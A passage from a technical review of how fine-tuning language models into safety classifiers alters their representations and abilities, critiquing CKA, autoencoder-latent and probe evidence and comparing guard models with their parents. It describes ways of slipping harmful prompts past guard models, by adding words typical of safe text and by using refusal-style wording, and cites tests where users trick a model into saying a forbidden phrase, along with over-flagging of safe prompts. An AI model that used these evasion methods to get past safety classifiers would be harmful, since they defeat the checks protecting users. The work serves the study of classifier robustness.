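| D: the request coordinate vanishes | 0.71 | 0.85 |

CKA falls further when training amplifies an old feature than when it adds a new one, so a researcher who took a low score as a sign of new features would rank these two cases in the wrong order. Cosine similarity falls slightly further when training adds a new feature.

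Even the order in which CKA ranks the cases depends on the size of the new coordinate. If x₃ were 3 instead of 1 for the first prompt, case C would score 0.61, below case B. CKA depends on how much of the variation between texts a change affects, whether or not the change comes from a new feature.

Amplifying one feature can also produce nearly the same CKA score as erasing another. As the harm coordinate in case B grows without limit, CKA falls towards 0.71, the score for erasing the request coordinate in case D. This happens because CKA ignores overall size, so making one feature much larger is equivalent to shrinking the other towards zero.

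In a real model, thousands of unchanged features would dilute all of these effects. If we add 4,094 unchanged coordinates with the same variance, uncorrelated with the first two, CKA is 0.992 in case B and 0.9999 in cases C and D. One new policy feature could therefore change many verdicts without visibly changing CKA.

### When CKA is too low or too high

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the texts all move the same way. Suppose a fraction ρ of them stay where they are and the rest move together in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

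ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the staying texts' average) / (average squared length of all texts) × √D

where the lengths refer to the original centred activations and D estimates the number of directions in which those activations vary. In the toy model, half the prompts have a harmful topic and would move, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1. The other two factors are 0.25/0.5 and √2, which again gives 0.71.

Real networks can score much lower. In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved the activations for all images of one class away from the others, in a direction that kept the classes apart. CKA dropped almost to 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image out of 10,000 could also produce a low score, but they had to be moved much further. They also trained the network so that a chart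 of the CKA scores between its layers looked like a Christmas tree, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%.

Classification training may well cause the first kind of movement, since it can raise the verdict margin on unsafe texts by moving their activations away from those of safe texts. A classifier could then have a low CKA with its parent even though the parent's probe still ranked texts perfectly. Computing CKA separately for safe and unsafe texts would help, because centring each group removes any shift common to the whole group.

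Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, brought CKA close to zero by displacing 2% of the points. They propose counting how often two models agree on comparisons such as "text A is closer to text B than to text C". Unrelated models agree about half the time, and displacing 2% of the points lowers agreement by at most about 6 percentage points. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that two models can agree on the order of all the distances between texts and still fail a CKA test, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances.

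CKA has the opposite problem when there are few texts. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated sets of random numbers. When both have d columns and n rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 64 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama Guard 3 8B, this is 0.98. With 10,000 texts it is still 0.29. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most CKA scores between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images, but a stable score can still be too high.

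Real activations vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which lowers the chance level. If they varied equally in 50 directions, unrelated models would score about 0.43 on 64 texts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend measuring the chance level directly by repeatedly shuffling the order of one model's texts, so that the rows no longer match, and recomputing the score. They count a real score as zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. They also warn against searching every pair of layers for the best match, since the best of many scores will be high by chance.

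The other remedy is a debiased version of CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the activations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that debiased CKA can be much too low if researchers record only a sample of a network's neurons. This is a problem for brain recordings but not for open-weight models, where researchers can record every coordinate.

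### Stable activations, unstable latents

Chopra's experiment on Gemma 3 1B shows how much the answer can depend on the measure. It involved no safety classifier, but one of its four tasks was classification. In that task, which uses the MultiNLI dataset, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chopra updated all the weights of the parent, the instruction-tuned Gemma. The latents came from a dictionary of 262,144 that Google had trained on the parent, and Chopra kept the dictionary frozen throughout.

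| Fine-tuning | Training examples | Cosine of activations, layer 7 | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of latents, layer 7 | Cosine of latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

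The classification task changed the latents most. Much of the change came early. After 400 examples, the similarity at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740. Chopra concludes that the features changed substantially even though the activations stayed stable, but the gap between the two measures has at least two less interesting explanations.

The cosine similarity of the activations may overstate how similar they are, because some models have a few coordinates with enormous values on almost any text. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how models translate negation, set such coordinates to zero in Gemma models before comparing directions, because they distort the similarity. Suppose one coordinate in Gemma 3 1B is always five times as large as the length of the rest of the vector. Fine-tuning could turn the rest of the vector at right angles to its original direction, and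 the cosine would still be 25/26, or about 0.96. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before it computes the latents, so a constant coordinate may affect the latents' similarity much less.

The other explanation is that the cosine of the latents may be too low. Each latent in this dictionary is zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose two latents have thresholds of 1 and inputs of 1.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuning changes the inputs to 0.9 and 1.1. The cosine between the two pairs of inputs is 0.98, but the latents change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), with a cosine of 0. If many inputs are near their thresholds, a small shift in them could therefore look like a wholesale change of features.

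The table suggests that the latents add some information about the kind of change, not just its size. Refusal training moved the layer 22 activations by at least 20% of their length, less than mathematics training, which moved them by at least 25%. Yet the latents differed from the parent's by the same amount in both cases. These are single training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Which features does fine-tuning disturb?

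To find out which features changed, Chopra subtracted the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's and extracted the main directions in which the differences varied. He then pushed the parent's activations along each direction by a typical amount and counted how often each latent switched on or off. For the directions that caused unusually many switches, he took the ten most affected latents and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort their descriptions into seven categories: code, structure, reasoning, persona, safety, multilingual text and "collateral", meaning unrelated to the model's work as an assistant.

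At layer 22, code was the largest category of latents for both mathematics training (5 of 20) and logical inference training (4 of 10). At layer 7, half of the ten latents for mathematics training were for unrelated trivia. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning inevitably causes collateral interference.

The evidence is weaker than that, because Chopra does not report how common each category is in the whole dictionary. If a quarter of all latents concerned code, ten drawn at random would include four or more code latents about 22% of the time. The share of unrelated latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, it was 43% with 16,384 latents, 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144. GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to default to "collateral" for anything that did not seem to fit an assistant's abilities, so the category probably includes many latents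 with vague descriptions.

The measurements also used held-out examples from the task each model was trained on, so they do not show how the code latents behave when a model reads code.

Oddly, few of the latents that refusal training disturbed concerned safety, which matters for classifiers. At layer 22, none of the ten most disturbed latents concerned safety. Four concerned reasoning, three structure and two code, and one was unrelated. At layer 7, two of 30 concerned safety. Refusal training may change how the model responds to harm without changing its safety latents, as the reweighting view predicts. Or the method may miss the relevant features. It counts only latents that switch on or off, so it would overlook a safety latent that was already active and became three times as strong. It also subtracts the average difference before looking for directions, which removes any signal that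 training added to every token. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves that kind of signal.

### Would a random shift do the same?

Chopra reports no comparison with random changes, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning. A simple control would be to add a random vector to the parent's activation for each token, with the same length as the shift from fine-tuning, and recompute the latents. If their similarity also fell to about 0.56, the number would reflect only the size of the shift.

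Choosing the random vector is the difficult part. Activations in Gemma 3 1B have 1,152 coordinates, and a vector drawn evenly from all directions typically has only about 3% of its length along any one direction. It would barely change the input to most latents, so fine-tuning could easily appear special just because it acts along directions the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) addresses the same problem in experiments on a model's outputs. Moving an activation towards another real activation alters the output sooner than moving it in a random direction, so the paper proposes a stricter baseline called "cov-random", a random mixture that does not depend on the original activation.

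A shift that follows the activations' natural variation would be a fair test for latents too. Another useful control would be a copy of Gemma trained for equally long on ordinary text. If its latents changed as much and in the same categories, neither classification nor refusal would explain the result.

The dictionary adds some uncertainty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 70% of latents differed between autoencoders trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. It traces part of this variation to a single dominant direction in the activations, which each autoencoder divides among a different set of latents. A small movement along that direction might switch one latent off and its neighbour on, with no change in meaning. The paper studied autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, whereas Gemma's use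 thresholds, so Gemma's may not behave this way. Repeating Chopra's measurements with a second autoencoder would show whether they do.

### Training a classifier on something else

Hossain and colleagues rely more heavily on CKA. They trained three finished classifiers further on harmless examples from Alpaca, then compared each classifier with its further-trained version. They did not include the parent models, so their experiment tests how fragile the classifiers are and provides little evidence about how classification training changed the parents.

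They trained rank-8 LoRA corrections on 4-bit versions of the models for three passes through the data (about 190 steps), then recorded the activation at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with a Fisher score, which is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations divided by the sum of the spreads within the two groups. They also defined a "safety subspace" of 32 directions, chosen to capture most of the variation among these prompts, with extra weight on the difference between the two averages.

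| Measure at the last layer | Granite Guardian 2B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Neither refusal nor compliance | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Cosine similarity with the original | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between the two averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
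| Share of the movement inside the safety subspace | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

These cosine similarities are much lower than Chopra's, which never fell below 0.96 with the same learning rate and number of examples and with every weight changed. Much of the difference probably comes from where each study measured. Chopra averaged over all tokens at layers well before the output, whereas these similarities come from the last token of the last layer. The vector there mainly determines the next word, and Alpaca teaches the model to begin an ordinary answer instead of a verdict. A large change in the vector's direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost any information about harm.

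In WildGuard, for example, the gap between the group averages shrank by 28% but the Fisher score hardly changed, so the spread within the groups must have shrunk by about as much. Hossain and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of this result. They say in one passage that the safety subspace survived and something after it failed, but in another they cite the smaller gap as evidence that the separation had eroded.

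### What the zeros suggest

Losing the boundary between harmful and harmless text would not by itself explain Granite Guardian's zeros, which Hossain and colleagues interpret as the boundary's complete destruction. Prompts about different subjects would still produce different activations, and those differences would keep CKA above zero. Chance would also raise CKA, because the researchers computed it from only 64 samples. An extreme outlier can push CKA towards zero, but it would also pull the two averages apart, and the distance between them here is 0.00.

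The simplest explanation is that the damaged model's last layer produced a vector of zeros for every prompt. Both averages, the distance between them, and the Fisher score would then be zero. Cosine similarity and CKA would become 0/0, which software often reports as 0 because it adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The movement inside the safety subspace would still be positive, because it would equal the length of the original activations there. The 0.77 in the table would then describe the original Granite Guardian, not the effect of fine-tuning. An identical non-zero vector for every prompt would also explain most of the figures, but it would have to be at right angles to the original activations by coincidence.

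Zeros like these could come from a numerical failure during 4-bit training or from an error in loading the model. The published version of the paper does not establish whether either happened. One of its figures gives the distance between the averages as 20.39 before fine-tuning and 0.04 after, while Hossain and colleagues' table gives 12.19 and 0.00. The figure may show a projection onto fewer dimensions.

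Granite Guardian did not collapse when fine-tuning included a penalty for moving activations inside the safety subspace. It refused 75% of the harmful prompts, and its activations had a CKA of 0.98 with the original model's. The penalty might have protected the safety features, as the researchers believe, or it might only have kept the training run stable. They measured CKA on the same prompts they had used for the penalty, so the high score is partly a direct result of the penalty. Repeating the unprotected run with several random seeds would show whether the model consistently collapses without it.

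The refusal rates don't help much either. With 20 test prompts, Llama Guard's apparent improvement from 5% to 15% is a change from one refusal to three. Training on Alpaca may also have only made it write sentences that contain the keywords counted as refusals. A better test would compare verdict margins on harmful and harmless prompts, using each classifier's own template, to measure how well it distinguishes the two.

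Hossain and colleagues also ran a larger test of WildGuard on four public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the harmless training and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. This is better evidence that behaviour changed, but it still concerns the text WildGuard writes, not its labels. They attribute the improvement to the penalty raising WildGuard's Fisher score from 0.118 to 0.153 and the distance between the averages from 37.1 to 62.7. But in their table, the Fisher score rises from 0.97 to 1.08 and the distance falls from 11.03 to 8.64. They do not explain the discrepancy.

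### Do classifiers concentrate safety in a few directions?

Hossain and colleagues propose that classifiers concentrate their safety information in a few directions. This would make classification efficient, but training that disturbed those directions would badly damage it. They call this the specialisation hypothesis, and cite as evidence Granite Guardian's collapse and the large share of activation movement inside the safety subspace.

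That share is well above what random movement would produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift has on average about √(32/4,096), or 9%, of its length inside any given 32 directions, compared with 51% for Llama Guard and 65% for WildGuard. However, the researchers chose the 32 directions because activations vary a lot along them, so almost any realistic change might fall largely inside them. They also had only 58 different prompts, 38 harmful and 20 harmless, which they repeated to make 80. Repeating the measurement with 32 directions chosen in the same way from harmless prompts alone would show whether the movement has anything to do with safety.

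The two classifiers that kept working do not clearly fit the hypothesis. WildGuard had more of its movement inside the safety subspace than Llama Guard, yet its Fisher score held up while Llama Guard's fell by a quarter. Only the refusal rates fit the hypothesis, and they are the least reliable numbers in the table. The researchers also did not measure how concentrated the safety information was before the extra training. They inferred it largely from how badly each model did afterwards, so those results cannot also be used to test the prediction.

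The paper also notes that Granite Guardian's refusals fell by 85 points, more than the drop of about 55 points that earlier work found in general chat models after similar training. The two figures come from different models and tests, and the 85-point drop may reflect a broken model.

The idea is plausible. In Jain and colleagues' small refusal-trained models, a single direction accounted for most of the variation among unsafe inputs, and amplifying one harm feature, as in case B, would have a similar effect in a classifier. To test the idea directly, researchers could remove the most informative directions one at a time from the activations of both the classifier and its parent, refitting a probe after each removal, until the probe could no longer tell harmful text from harmless text. If classification training concentrates safety information, the probe should fail after fewer removals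 in the classifier than in its parent. Fine-tuning both models on the same harmless data would then show whether the classifier is also more fragile.

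## What the classifier gains and what it loses elsewhere

Researchers have to give a classifier and its parent model the same tests to find out which abilities the classifier has gained or lost, because differences in weights and activations do not show this. Developers rarely publish such results. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) has the fullest comparison, covering both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard (120b and 20b) and their parents.

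### gpt-oss-safeguard and its parent

The table gives scores in per cent, with the parent's score first.

| Test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| Internal moderation test, several policies at once | 32.5 → 46.3 | 32.1 → 43.6 |
| OpenAI's public moderation set (F1) | 80.4 → 82.9 | 78.7 → 82.9 |
| ToxicChat, user messages to a chatbot (F1) | 76.7 → 79.3 | 75.9 → 79.9 |
| Multilingual MMLU, high reasoning effort | 81.3 → 80.9 | 75.7 → 76.8 |
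| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 16.8 → 14.2 | 6.7 → 7.2 |
| Protecting a phrase the developer has forbidden | 90.9 → 78.9 | 66.1 → 43.9 |
| Protecting a password set by the developer | 100 → 99.1 | 94.6 → 92.1 |
| BBQ bias test, ambiguous questions | 87 → 93 | 79 → 91 |

The largest gain was on the internal moderation test, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. This scoring magnifies small improvements. OpenAI does not say how many policies each prompt contained, but suppose there were ten, with independent errors. A model that was right on each policy 89.4% of the time would get all ten right 32.5% of the time, and one that was right 92.6% of the time would get all ten right 46.3% of the time. The 14-point gain could therefore come from an improvement of about three points per policy. The gains on the two public sets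 were similarly small, because the parents were already close to the classifiers when given a written policy.

The safeguard models mostly kept their general knowledge. On Multilingual MMLU, a set of exam-style questions professionally translated into 14 languages, the two models scored within about a point of their parent models at high reasoning effort, and 4.0 and 5.2 points higher at low effort. The gains at low effort may simply come from longer reasoning, but OpenAI does not report how long the models reasoned.

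The larger model's SimpleQA score fell by 2.6 points, although OpenAI also describes these results as on par. With about 4,000 questions, that drop is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's rate of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, so it did not become more cautious. The smaller model improved slightly, so the training does not consistently damage factual recall.

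The clearest losses were in obeying instructions about what not to write. In the phrase-protection test, the developer forbids a phrase such as "access granted" and the user tries to trick the model into producing it. Both safeguard models did worse than their parents, whether the ban was in the developer message or in the system message, which outranks it. This happened even though OpenAI had included examples of conflicting instructions in the training and taught the models to follow the higher-ranking one. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the losses.

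One possible cause is that the models quote the user's message, which may contain the forbidden phrase. A model trained to justify its verdicts may repeat the text it is judging. This would also explain why scores for protecting passwords hardly fell, since the user does not know the password and quoting the user would not reveal it. Reading the failed answers would show whether the models were quoting.

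The training that made both safeguard models better at recognising disallowed content also made them slightly less safe, on average, as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's harder chat-safety test uses realistic conversations in 11 categories of disallowed content and measures how often the model's reply is not unsafe. Each safeguard model scored lower than its parent in 9 of the 11 categories, with average falls of 3.2 and 2.2 points. The larger model's score for self-harm intent fell from 95.0% to 86.4%, but the smaller model's score for sexual content involving minors rose from 86.6% to 96.7%.

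The improvement on BBQ is easier to understand. Its ambiguous questions ask about people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. Learning to label text under a written policy may also teach a model to rely on what the text states.

OpenAI has not published the training mix, so we don't know how many of these changes come from learning to classify. Training gpt-oss for equally long on ordinary conversations would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

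### Classifiers with a fixed list of categories

These results may not carry over to a classifier such as Llama Guard. Learning to reason from a written policy uses many of the parent model's abilities, but Llama Guard learns to produce only a few label tokens, so it could lose far more of them. A search found no results comparing Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard with their parent models on general benchmarks.

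A standard benchmark would also be hard to interpret, because it scores what the model writes. *ThinkGuard* (2025), which introduces a classifier that explains its verdicts, reports that Llama Guard 3 sometimes just repeated "unsafe" when its prompt contained examples of fuller answers. If such a model scored zero on a history exam, the score would reveal little about how much knowledge of history the model retains.

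The closest substitute is an experiment with a new classifier. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on 42,000 synthetic conversations to answer with one token indicating whether a conversation involved cyber harm. After training, the model scored 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 85.4% for the original model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the trained model scored 59.6% and the original scored 59.5%.

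The training helped with tasks it did not include. It raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before giving a verdict, although the classification data contained no examples of such reasoning. The trained model was also more likely to describe dangerous actions as suspicious when it summarised an AI agent's work.

Two benchmarks cannot rule out losses in other abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice. If OpenAI had tested only multilingual MMLU, for example, it would have missed the losses in phrase protection.

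Other kinds of supervised fine-tuning can do much more damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or nutrition against their parent models. Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. A model trained to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". The nutrition model based on Qwen3-8B identified requests unrelated to food only 10.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% for its parent. Across the three nutrition models, the share of answers in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

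The nutrition models may have given the kind of answer they were trained to give even where it did not belong, without having forgotten other languages or what counts as food. Llama Guard similarly gives its trained answer in the wrong place when it repeats "unsafe".

### Is the ability erased or masked?

Training can erase an ability, or leave it intact but hide it behind a new answer format. Suppose a parent model completes "The capital of France is" with logits of 12 for "Paris", 8 for "Lyon" and 3 for "safe". If classification training adds 12 to the logit of "safe" on every prompt, the classifier will answer "safe". "Paris" still leads "Lyon" by 4, so comparing only those two logits would show that the knowledge is intact. If training had erased the fact, the two cities would have similar logits. The compact Llama Guard 3-1B could not write "Paris" in either case, because its output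 vocabulary has only 20 tokens.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how training on new facts can produce this kind of masking. In their simplest model, a vector called a key represents the subject of each fact:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction shared by all subjects, e is specific to one subject, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a matrix to get a hidden vector h, rescales h to a fixed length, and computes the answer from the result.

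Suppose the new facts all have answers in one part of the vocabulary. Early in training, the errors on these facts push the hidden vectors in a common direction. If δ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors, each old fact's vector changes at a rate of about −αδ. The old vectors therefore move together, keeping nearly the same relative positions, but the shift makes the new answers more likely. The model stops giving the old answers even though it still represents the differences between the old facts.

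The shift can also reverse without any training on the old facts. Because the network fixes the length of each vector, a large common component shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common component becomes a hindrance, so training reduces it and recall of the old facts partly returns. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause a slower, lasting loss.

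Palit and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo 2 1B when they trained it on facts about invented people. With real products, whose names give clues to their manufacturers, the old facts did not return. In both cases, they restored most of the old facts by removing the largest rank-one component from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

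Safety classification resembles the product case, because every answer comes from a small set of words and the text always contains clues to the right one. Training would therefore be unlikely to undo a shift towards "safe" and "unsafe". But the effect on other tasks also depends on α. Classification prompts share a long template that ordinary questions lack, so the two kinds of prompt may have little in common, and the shift may hardly affect ordinary questions.

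This could explain why Martin and Roger found no loss on general benchmarks but did find a failure they call sticking. After training Qwen3-8B to detect cyber harm, they gave it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French. The model tended to answer yes when the conversation involved cyber harm, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem.

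Four tests can help to distinguish erased abilities from masked ones.

| Test | Result if masked | Result if erased | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the template, or compare only the valid answers | The right answer returns | The model still fails | The parent may also fail with that template |
| Fit a linear probe | It works as well as in the parent | It works less well at every layer | The probe may rely on keywords |
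| Retrain briefly on a few examples | Accuracy on other examples recovers fast | Recovery is as slow as in a model that never had the ability | Retraining may teach the ability afresh |
| Remove the main component of the weight change | The ability returns | The loss remains | The change may not have one main component |

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) briefly retrained a model that seemed to have lost its first task within 150 steps of starting a second. Retraining at that point restored nearly 100% of its accuracy on the first task, and retraining at the end of the second task still restored 96%. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them are often enough. If the retraining is meant to test for factual knowledge, the test questions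 must be about facts absent from the retraining examples. A control model is more important when testing for a general skill, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments with plot twists.

Probes need controls too, because a probe that relies on telltale words could suggest that an ability survived fine-tuning when the probe is detecting only vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of some safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed such words. Losing information alone would have left the AUROC near 0.5, so the edited texts must still have contained a cue that led those probes to the wrong label.

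The first test would take little compute on Llama Guard 3 8B. A researcher could give it multiple-choice questions in plain text, without the safety template, compare only the logits for A, B, C and D, and then run the same test on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. If the two models score about the same, Llama Guard's inability to hold a conversation probably comes from the format it was trained on.

### Narrowing within the task

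A classifier can also end up handling a narrower range of cases in its own task if it relies on wording that happened to accompany one label in its training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A model can therefore reduce its loss by treating refusal wording as evidence of safety, even though a reply can refuse and still contain harmful content. The researchers found this weakness in several families of classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies were much less susceptible.

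They then searched seven classifiers for attention heads and MLP neurons responsible for the error. Switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of these components reduced the failures by 79% on average on WildGuard's test set, while average F1 on unaltered replies fell by only 0.3 points. But average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen to keep F1 nearly level. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the classifiers labelling more replies "harmful" in general. Feng and colleagues did not examine the parent models, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning created these components or repurposed existing ones.

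Single words can have a similar effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) identified the words most typical of safe prompts in two classifiers' training data and added them to 683 harmful prompts. With the most words added, WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 of the prompts, compared with about 5 implied by its recall on the original prompts. NVIDIA's NemoGuard accepted 135, compared with an implied 40 or so.

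One attempt to correct WildGuard's reliance on words typical of harmful prompts was to shuffle each prompt to destroy its meaning, score the result, and subtract a multiple of that score from the original prompt's score. At full strength, this raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Raising the threshold for flagging prompts would have a similar effect, so the method does not clearly make WildGuard better at understanding prompts.

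*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) appears to offer a counterexample. Its classifier, also trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flags only 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include prompts that sound harmful, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" But XSTest may be easy for a classifier trained on this dataset. Tasawong and colleagues found that words typical of safe prompts make up 29% of XSTest's harmless prompts, close to the 33% in WildGuard's training data. In OR-Bench, another set of prompts that sound harmful, the share is only 15%. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest and 39.9% on OR-Bench, although some of that gap could come from different proportions of harmful prompts.

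The threshold can also make a classifier look overcautious on one benchmark and lax on another. *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. But on WildGuard's test set, Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B missed 58% of harmful prompts, and 92% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the texts it rates 90% likely to be unsafe really are unsafe. Training can keep raising a classifier's confidence after it already has the right answer, because the loss on an unsafe example keeps falling as the verdict margin grows. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the guard models of that time tended to be overconfident and were badly calibrated on adversarial text.

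Those results do not show whether classification training made calibration worse, because they do not include the parent models' scores. Martin and Roger did compare Qwen3-8B before and after training, on transcripts of AI agents and on reasoning traces with a hidden side task. The original model's scores were poorly centred, and training generally made them more balanced and better separated. The boundary between the two verdicts was therefore generally in a better place, but the stated probabilities may still have been inaccurate.

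Existing classifiers can also fail when the policy concerns a different kind of behaviour. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) found that several, including Qwen3Guard, transferred poorly to judging the actions of AI agents. After the researchers fine-tuned a model based on Qwen3Guard on examples of agent behaviour, its recall reached 77.9%, well above the original's. They attribute the improvement to decision boundaries that better match the new task. They do not report how the model Qwen3Guard was fine-tuned from performs, so the poor transfer could reflect a weakness in that model as well as narrowing caused by safety fine-tuning.

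Martin and Roger made that comparison for policies written into the prompt. Training Qwen3-8B on cyber harm alone improved its detection of dangerous agent behaviour 75% as much as training directly on agent data would have. But the model also became more likely to flag chemical harm and misinformation when the policy covered only cyber attacks. Both results could come from the model learning a broad idea of harm, which helps it detect harms that a new policy covers but also makes it flag harms outside that policy.

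Varying the policy during training should reduce the false alarms. Llama Guard varied its list of categories, so a model that flagged every kind of harm regardless of the list would have a higher loss. Training a classifier on a single unchanging question does not penalize it for ignoring the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard, which was trained to work from the policy in its prompt, improved most on the test with several policies at once.

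### Which training methods forget less?

Recent studies of forgetting compare ways of fine-tuning, but none of them tests a safety classifier. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train only a small number of parameters. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one exception, a low-capacity setting for a Qwen model, it caused the most, because the selected runs included one with an unusually high learning rate. The learning rate can therefore matter as much as the method.

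*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training BERT on several language tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5% against 59.5%). LoRA must therefore have learned the tasks less well to begin with, which left less to forget.

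*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about the same amount of forgetting with LoRA and full fine-tuning when LoRA covered all the attention and linear layers. Its explanation is that the models could already translate well, so neither method had to change them much. The same may be true of safety classification, since probes can already separate harmful from harmless text in many parent models. NVIDIA's use of LoRA for Nemotron Safety Guard v3 is therefore not strong evidence that the classifier kept more of its parent's abilities than it would have with full fine-tuning.

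Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on someone else's. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove one reason for this in a simple linear classifier. If "4" and "four" are both correct, a reward for correctness treats them alike, while supervised training also copies the teacher's preference between them. Suppose each class has M equivalent wordings and the model starts with no preference. One supervised step then shifts the weights for wording a by an average of

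(η/2)(ρ(a) − 1/M) μ

apart from any change along the direction that determines the correct class. Here η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses that wording for its class, and μ is the average vector for prompts in the new task. This shift can lead to wrong answers on an earlier task.

The proof requires the teacher to favour one wording more strongly in one class than in the other. A classifier's training data always use "safe" for one class and "unsafe" for the other, so ρ is 1 for both words. Under the formula, both words' weights shift equally, so the difference between their scores stays the same. This cause of forgetting should therefore have little effect on a classifier with fixed one-word verdicts.

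The source of the training answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, whose own answers were presumably closer to Qwen3-32B's. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult test outside the training data, the Qwen3 14B model even outperformed the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised training taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions faster than reinforcement learning did, but preserved fewer of the parent model's circuits.

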